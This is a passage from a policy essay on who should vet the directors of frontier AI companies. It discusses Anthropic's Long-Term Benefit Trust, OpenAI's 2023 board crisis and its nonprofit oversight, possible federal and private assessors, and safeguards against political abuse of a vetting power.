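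Staff would also be easier to find, since they would not need the standing to confront a chief executive. Nine out of ten technical researchers in the funnel were too junior for a board, but many could do this work, and a few years of it would be good training for a future director. The committee's chair would still need more time than the other members. Bank chairs declare about twice as many days as ordinary non-executives, which would mean nearly 90 days a year here, even with staff.

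## Should vetting test a director's commitment to the company's mission?

A director with the time and knowledge to question a safety report may still want to release the model as fast as possible. That would be an ordinary business opinion at a company that exists only to make money, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted a public purpose. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

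As public benefit corporations, both companies must balance their purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people they affect, though on safety and security OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. Delaware's statute doesn't specify how much weight each consideration gets, so two directors could read the same test results, vote opposite ways on a release because they care about different things, and both stay within the law. A public benefit corporation must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, but it writes the report itself.

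### How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's founders tried to deal with this by letting people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. Those people are the five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who serve one-year terms. The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, set up to pursue a goal instead of benefiting named people, and its goal is the same as Anthropic's.

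Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it wanted people with "thoughtfulness, strong character, and a deep understanding" of AI's risks and benefits. Trustees now elect new trustees, much as hospital boards do. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers.

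In October 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only original trustee still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported. A rule against holding shares does not stop trustees from hoping for a senior job at the company they help to oversee, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

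In October, the Trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) because one of its four board seats had been empty since May, and loops noted that the company's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break ties. The Trust's right to choose a majority of the board gives little protection in a close vote on a release while one of its seats is empty.

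Between elections, the trustees advise the company and receive advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. They can also request information, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them.

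### What the 2026 filing changed

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' special share fills the three board seats that the Trust does not. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust's influence should grow as founders leave.

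For now, founders have a say in both halves of the system. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic used its exemption as a controlled company to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust.

In 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without its consent. The online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this might leave the Trust with little real authority. Mowshowitz concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

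Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, regards this kind of override as a strength. In Gioino's *Harvard Law* (2026), a Fortune article about the earlier arrangement, he said that trustees who knew investors could remove them would be careful not to go too far. That may be true of reckless trustees, but the Trust matters most when founders and staff want to do something dangerous and the trustees object, and founders and staff can now overrule the Trust. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

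### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI was then controlled by a nonprofit whose directors owed their duty to its mission. The board had shrunk from nine members to six that year, reportedly because the remaining directors could not agree on replacements.

| Director | Background | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive | Lost his job and board seat, then regained the job within a week and the seat in 2024 |
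| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president | Lost his board seat, resigned from the company and returned with Altman |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | Voted to dismiss Altman, then called for his return and left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University | Voted to dismiss Altman and left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur active in effective altruism | Voted to dismiss Altman and left the board |
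| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board |

Toner had joined the board for her knowledge of AI policy and safety, and Sutskever had more technical knowledge than almost anyone in the field. Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He set them out for the board in a 52-page memo. thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026) reported that much of the memo's material, including screenshots, had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

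Most of what the directors later described concerned honesty. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes Murati as saying that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the business.

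The board announced the dismissal on November 17 and gave staff almost no explanation beyond Altman's lack of candour. McCauley said directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly the whole staff threatened to accept. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and that would have fallen through if OpenAI collapsed. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, supported Altman's return, as did Sutskever. Altman was back in charge five days after his dismissal.

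OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the previous board had dismissed him because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It criticised them for acting quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and the directors who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

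Sutskever agreed with part of the criticism, saying in a 2025 deposition that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced in board matters. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make profits. The testimony from 2026 came from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards business. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case did not decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

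### Would better directors have changed the result?

More commitment to the mission would probably have made no difference. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Interviewers would be unlikely to find a candidate more willing to put the mission ahead of the business.

More knowledge of AI would not have helped much either, because the dispute was about whether Altman had been honest with the board. Experience of running a board might have helped. An experienced chair could have asked outside lawyers to check Murati's material, found a permanent successor, spoken to Microsoft in confidence and prepared a public explanation. The chair might also have decided that the board could not win, and used the evidence to bargain for more independent directors.

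The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it lacked practical power over employees who could leave together for a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing and had rights to its technology. No fitness test for directors would have changed this. A right to advance notice of major launches would have helped earlier, because directors could have pointed to a clear breach instead of a pattern of behaviour that was difficult to prove.

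Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter draw a harsher lesson, warning of "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that guardians of a mission will achieve the opposite of what they want. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and state divestment followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

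Fried argues that OpenAI's directors failed in the same way, because Altman stayed while the directors and many researchers who cared about safety left. This seems somewhat overstated. D'Angelo kept his seat, and OpenAI has since recruited Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano to oversee safety. Nobody can know how the company would have treated safety if the board had done nothing. But both cases suggest that a committed director with poor judgment about power can damage the mission.

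### The case for a test

Directors can use their expertise to pursue growth as easily as to limit risk, and directors of American banks may have used theirs for growth before 2008. A director who understood frontier models could help a developer release a model as quickly as it could justify, and the law would seldom stop them. For the mission to affect decisions, the company has to choose directors who will give it some weight.

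A test could also protect the company from directors who join mainly for money or prestige. Charities have long had the same worry about famous trustees who rarely attend meetings.

### The case against

The first difficulty is that anyone can profess commitment. Altman co-founded OpenAI to pursue its mission, Toner voted to dismiss him for the sake of that mission, and Musk sued him, alleging that he had betrayed it. All three could have passed an interview about whether AI should benefit humanity. More specific questions would not solve the problem, because sincere people disagree about what the mission requires. One director may think that a slower release protects the public, while another thinks it lets a less careful rival take the lead.

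A test of commitment to the mission would tend to measure agreement with whoever grades it. If the chief executive has a say, a candidate who thinks the company has misunderstood its mission may look uncommitted, although the board most needs directors like that. An expertise rule can already produce a board whose members think alike, and this test would add to the problem.

Testing by a US government agency would raise constitutional problems. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of the Communist Party to serve as officers of labour unions, which, like AI developers, are private bodies. In 2013 it ruled that the government could not require organisations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS. A rule that directors must affirm that advanced AI could be catastrophic would invite a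 similar challenge. A regulator would face less legal risk if it asked about conduct instead. Anthropic's trustees can ask candidates about their beliefs because the First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies.

### What an assessor can check instead

| Evidence | What an assessor could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | A list of shares, options and family interests, and the sale of any stake in a developer | Friendships and hopes of a future job |
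| Past conduct | An example of opposing something profitable, confirmed by people on both sides | Candidates who have never faced such a choice |
| Written undertakings | Promises to read the safety evidence before voting, record reasons and wait before taking a job at the company | Directors who comply only on paper |
| Recusal | Leaving decisions in which the director has a personal interest | Interests that the whole board shares |

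Holdings are the easiest evidence of commitment to verify, but promises about them need careful reading. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which is good evidence of generosity but does not make them financially disinterested. Each holds about 240 million shares, so the 20 percent each keeps would be worth more than $3 billion at $70 a share, the bottom of the price range in Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*. Even the part promised to charity gives a founder some reason to want a high share price, because a higher price means a larger gift.

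Past conduct is probably the best available measure of commitment. An assessor could ask a candidate to describe a time when they held up a project their employer wanted, and what they lost by doing so. "I always raise concerns when I have them" is a weak answer. A former drug company executive who had stopped a trial could name the trial, the evidence and the colleagues who objected, whom the assessor could then call. Sutskever's case shows the limits of this evidence, since he opposed his chief executive at great personal sacrifice and then reversed himself within days.

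Charities also rely mostly on undertakings about conduct. In England and Wales, new trustees typically sign a declaration that they understand the charity's purposes and are not legally barred from serving, but they do not have to swear that they believe in those purposes. US charities must state in their annual tax return whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy and whether directors must disclose their interests annually. An AI developer could publish the same information about its directors, and a regulator could penalise a false declaration without judging anyone's opinions.

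Recusal works best for a narrow conflict. When D'Angelo voted on whether to remove Altman, his company, Quora, was running Poe, a service that offered OpenAI's chatbots alongside competitors'. He could have recused himself from a decision about a rival product, and the board would still have had enough votes. But if a developer pays every director in shares, they all have a financial interest in an early release and cannot all recuse themselves. This is another reason to pay directors in cash.

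## Who should vet the directors?

A candidate's list of shareholdings or story about a cancelled drug trial is only useful if somebody checks it and is willing to reject a candidate the company wants. No public official does this for AI developers today. Shareholders, trustees or a parent organisation choose the directors. The table compares the people who could vet them.

| Assessor | Knowledge of frontier AI | Independence from the company | Independence from politics | Power to refuse or remove |
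|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominating committee and shareholders | Varies, but the committee sees confidential documents | Low, especially where founders control the vote | Fairly high | Full |
| Controlling nonprofit, as at OpenAI | High among two of its directors | Low while the two boards overlap | Fairly high | Full |
| Commerce Department's AI standards centre | High | Fairly high, with some shared staff | Low | None |
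| New federal regulator | Congress would have to pay for it | High | Depends on who can dismiss its leaders | Whatever Congress grants |
| Private body licensed by government | Potentially high | Doubtful if the developer chooses and pays it | Fairly high | Whatever the law attaches to its certificate |
| Professional body | AI safety has no such body yet | Doubtful, because members may work for developers | High | Expulsion, which matters only if the law requires membership |

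None of them does well in every column, which is a reason to split the job. For example, one body could test a candidate's knowledge and another could make the decision.

### The company and its shareholders

A nominating committee, the group of directors who propose new directors, knows which skills the board lacks and can spend months persuading a reluctant researcher to serve. It also has a reason to avoid candidates who might challenge the company's leadership, especially when an executive sits on the committee, as Daniela Amodei does at Anthropic.

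Shareholders could reject a bad choice, but they usually see one candidate for each seat and a paragraph about that person's career. Under Delaware's default rule, an unopposed candidate needs only one vote to win, though many large companies have adopted a stricter standard. Zuckerberg and Musk hold enough votes to decide most of these elections at Meta and SpaceX, respectively.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorneys general

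At OpenAI, the nonprofit Foundation chooses the operating company's directors. State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave California and Delaware a say when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Both agreed not to object in return for commitments. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promised that the Foundation's board would have the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a power to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments and adds that OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

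Several of California's conditions concern the directors:

- Most of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's own board decides who is.
- Only independent directors may sit on the Group's nominating committee.
- People who sit on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each. The Group's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it.
- The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

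None of these conditions requires a director to know anything about AI, and neither attorney general can veto a candidate. California may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that need 21 days' notice, such as a sale of the company, and not to vet new directors.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that shareholders, as well as the Foundation, can remove directors. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three directors on a board of nine. Removing a director this way would be hard, because the Foundation held 26 percent of the common shares after the restructuring. If the Foundation opposed a removal, the holders of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement.

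The overlap between the boards is a more serious weakness. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the Group's board in October 2026, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. When the Foundation reviews the Group's directors, most of the people voting are judging themselves and their colleagues. The same problem affects decisions about independence. Not For Private Gain noted that the two bankers who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Both sit on the board that has to decide whether those ties affect their judgment.

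Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter has since given some evidence, testifying in 2026 that the Foundation's safety committee had formally asked twice for a model to be delayed, that its requests for data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging about oversight of releases, but it doesn't show that the Foundation would reject or remove a colleague as a director.

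If the Foundation appointed directors who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them, the attorneys general could in principle intervene. Intervention would probably take a long time. They have this power only because a charity controls OpenAI, and no attorney general has the same power over Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX. Voters in both states also elect their attorneys general, so this supervision is subject to politics too.

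### A federal agency

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, so it has some of the most relevant knowledge in the federal government. But it has no regulatory authority, as King notes, and its links with developers would complicate vetting. Paul Christiano is still a senior technical adviser there while he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation says he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. He could hardly vet directors of OpenAI's competitors either, so CAISI would lose one of its best-qualified assessors.

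The FRONTIER Act's new under secretary for AI security would have more power. But the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the same department could refuse directors, a developer might accept an unfair refusal to avoid annoying the people who could suspend its next model.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, considered the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as possible licensing authorities. Smith warned that machine learning expertise was concentrated in industry and universities and that any regulator would need its own technical staff. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an independent agency whose commissioners would serve staggered terms, be confirmed by the Senate and be divided almost equally between the parties. Such terms protect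 commissioners less than they once did, because President Trump dismissed Democratic members of several similar commissions in 2025 before their terms ended. ControlAI also suggests funding the agency through fees. This would make it less dependent on Congress, but a handful of developers might then supply much of its budget.

An agency that only vetted directors would have very little to do. If the law covered three safety directors at each of five developers, and each director served five years, the agency would vet about three directors a year.

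### Private and professional assessors

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to join would get protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose this protection, so careful developers would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

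Under Ball's proposal, private bodies would certify developers' safety practices, but a legislature could also make certification depend on the competence of a developer's safety directors. The bodies would have to hire from the industry they judged, so Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, barring people who recently worked for a developer from the bodies' boards, and capping the proportion of staff from the industry.

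The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo outside verification, though each could choose its verifier. The verifier would assess the company's governance practices and safety framework, and send the results to the company and the under secretary at the same time every six months. It could reasonably ask whether the board understands the reports it receives. King expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. A developer might still prefer a lenient one. The Commerce Department could revoke a careless verifier's licence, but assigning verifiers by lot would prevent developers from choosing lenient ones in the first place.

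A professional body might vet directors alongside a regulator, as happens with senior posts in British insurance. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries issues practising certificates for roles such as an insurer's chief actuary, and the Prudential Regulation Authority separately approves the person for the job. AI safety has no comparable profession with an agreed exam and a tribunal that can expel people. A new body would have to recruit its first members from the same few hundred researchers whom developers employ, fund or want on their boards. It could supply examiners fairly soon but would need years to earn the authority to exclude anyone.

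### Directors whom the US government already approves

The US government already approves some directors of defence contractors that handle classified information, if the contractor comes under foreign ownership, control or influence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this means that a foreign interest could direct the contractor's affairs in a way that might expose secrets, including by influencing who joins its board.

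Suppose a European aerospace group buys an American company that makes parts for spy satellites. The company is ineligible for access to classified information until the new owner accepts limits on its own influence. If the owner refuses to negotiate, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency will invalidate the company's security clearance, according to *FOCI and the SF-328*, a guide for contractors.

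ZRG Partners' *Navigating Board Requirements of the US National Industrial Security Program* describes the main arrangements for majority owners. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps its own representatives on the board but must accept three outside directors with security clearances. Under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, three cleared US citizens join the board and the owner's representatives cannot sit on it. The owner then "relinquishes most ownership rights" to the three citizens (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

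The owner nominates candidates, and the agency decides whether to accept them. Each candidate submits a CV, answers a questionnaire, signs a certificate in front of a witness and undergoes a background investigation. *Qualifications for Outside Directors/Proxy Holders/Trustees*, which the agency published under its former name, Defense Security Service, requires candidates to be resident US citizens who can insulate the company from its owner and "completely disinterested individuals with no prior involvement with the company". Any earlier financial involvement disqualifies a candidate, according to lawyers at Holland & Knight (2024).

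Approved directors sit on a permanent Government Security Committee with any cleared executives who are also directors. According to the compliance firm ISI, the committee normally meets every quarter, and its members' duty under the security rules overrides their duty to the company if the two conflict. The committee oversees visits, shared services and electronic communications between the company and its owner. Its members must make sure the agency learns of any known attempt to break the agreement, according to *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*.

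These directors can be hard for owners to remove. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) warns that a director whom the owner wants to replace may complain to the government about improper control. This is a drawback if the director is simply bad at the job, but a safety director at an AI developer could benefit from the same protection.

The scheme is a routine part of American business. About 256 people a year fill in the nomination form, which takes some 45 minutes, according to PolicyRisk's *DoD Updates Form to Keep Secrets Safe from Foreign Snoops* (2026). But the agency mainly checks that a candidate is loyal and unconnected to the owner, which is easier than judging whether someone understands model tests. Its rule against prior involvement would have kept Christiano, a former employee, off OpenAI's board. The agency can also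 put strong pressure on companies because they need clearances to keep their contracts, whereas an AI developer could give up government work and continue training models.

### Before or after the appointment

Vetting directors before they take up a post (ex ante vetting) keeps unsuitable ones from ever voting, but it leaves the seat empty in the meantime. The ECB's vetting took 113 days on average in 2025. Anthropic released a major model about every seven weeks in 2026, so a director vetted at the ECB's pace would miss two releases.

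Ex post vetting lets a director start at once, but a director who is refused must then be removed, as at banks. Companies would probably resist a removal more than an early refusal, and the authority might tolerate a mediocre director to avoid the dispute.

Disqualification bans a director after misconduct. It doesn't delay appointments and restricts far fewer people than vetting directors in advance, but it often comes late. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority banned Paul Flowers five years after the Co-operative Bank revealed its shortage of capital. A settlement can be much quicker. In September 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk over his tweets about taking Tesla private. He settled two days later without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to step down as Tesla's chairman for three years, though he remained chief executive and a director. But an authority can only disqualify someone it can accuse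 of misconduct, and failing to understand a safety report usually breaks no law.

A law could combine the three approaches by requiring prior approval for the few directors who oversee safety, notification for the rest, and disqualification of any director who commits serious misconduct.

### Developers incorporated abroad

A federal law could cover any company that trains or sells frontier models in the United States, so an American developer could not escape it by moving its registration abroad. Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The Federal Reserve makes foreign banks with large US operations put their American subsidiaries under a US holding company, which has its own board. Congress could likewise require a French or Chinese developer to sell through a US subsidiary with approved directors. Those directors could stop a release to American customers, but the parent's directors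 would still decide which models to train and how to secure them. The rule would have even less effect on developers such as DeepSeek, which need no subsidiary to reach American users because they publish model weights for anyone to download.

Congress could instead accept vetting by a developer's home country if that country's standards were similar. This might work with Britain or the EU, once either had such a scheme for AI developers. It would be a poor safeguard if the home government chose directors for their loyalty.

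### How a government could misuse the power

In 2026, the US government showed how much pressure it can apply without a licensing law. An executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got permission for a broad launch about twelve days later. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often criticises the administration, recounts these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier* and warns that a president could secretly favour friendly companies. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but outsiders cannot easily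 tell whether it was because the government has not published its framework.

A power to vet directors could be abused in similar ways. Officials could reject a critic on a pretext, or suggest privately that a friend of the administration would be approved. They could also leave a nomination undecided. At Anthropic, doing this to one nomination by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could deprive the Trust's directors of their majority.

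Informal pressure is hard to prove. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its views. The NRA could sue because it was the target, but a developer that dropped a candidate after a phone call would have little reason to complain, and the candidate might never find out why they were dropped.

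Published criteria would make it harder for officials to reject someone for an unstated reason, particularly if the law also forbade them to consider a candidate's political opinions. Written reasons would give a court something to review. If a missed deadline counted as approval, officials could not reject a candidate by delaying. Candidates should be able to appeal even if the company has given up, because the company may be reluctant to challenge a government with which it has other business.

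Ball would give the licensing commission strong but narrow powers, with no broad authority to write rules. The same limit would suit a body that vets directors. The Center for American Progress also raises the possibility of letting Congress override decisions about models. Letting Congress override decisions about directors would probably make matters worse, because it would turn a dispute about one person's competence into a partisan vote.

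### One design, from nomination to decision

Suppose the fictional developer from the earlier example wants to replace the evaluator who resigned. It nominates a researcher who has tested frontier models at a nonprofit for six years. The law covers only the three seats on the developer's safety committee, and a three-member federal commission decides whether to approve the nominee.

| Day | Step | Safeguard |
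|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer files its own assessment, the candidate's financial interests and her references | The form and criteria are public |
| 5 | The commission accepts the file or lists what is missing | It may ask only once |
| 6 to 25 | Examiners from a licensed private body call her references and give her an old risk report to question | The commission picks the body by lot, excluding any that works for a developer |
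| 26 | The examiners send their findings to the commission, the developer and the candidate | Nobody can edit them first |
| 35 | The commission raises any objections | The candidate has a week to reply |
| 45 | The commission approves her, sets a condition or refuses, with reasons | If it misses the deadline, she is approved |
| 46 to 75 | A court hears any appeal | She can appeal without the developer |

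The examiners find that she asks good questions about the old report and notices when an answer is vague. They also find that the developer gave her nonprofit special computing credits and that she tested its models until the spring. On day 35 the commission objects to both ties. She agrees to stop using the credits and to stop testing for the company while she is a director, and on day 45 the commission approves her on those conditions. Until she is approved, she can attend meetings as a non-voting observer. At Anthropic's 2026 release pace, the seat would have no vote during about one release.

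Suppose she had also written an article attacking the export controls of June 2026, and a White House official asked the commission to reject her. The law would require the commissioners to disclose that contact publicly. If they refused her and cited weak technical knowledge as the reason, she could show the court the examiners' findings. If they stalled, she would join the board on day 45.

With automatic approval, an understaffed commission might let an unsuitable director through. The commission could ask a court to remove that director later, but it should not have the power to remove directors itself. An official who can dismiss a sitting director can influence every vote that director casts, whereas refusing a candidate affects only one appointment.

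Under this procedure, a developer could still nominate only people it expected the administration to like. But the chief executive and most of the board would remain outside the commission's authority, so officials could not use the procedure to take control of the company.
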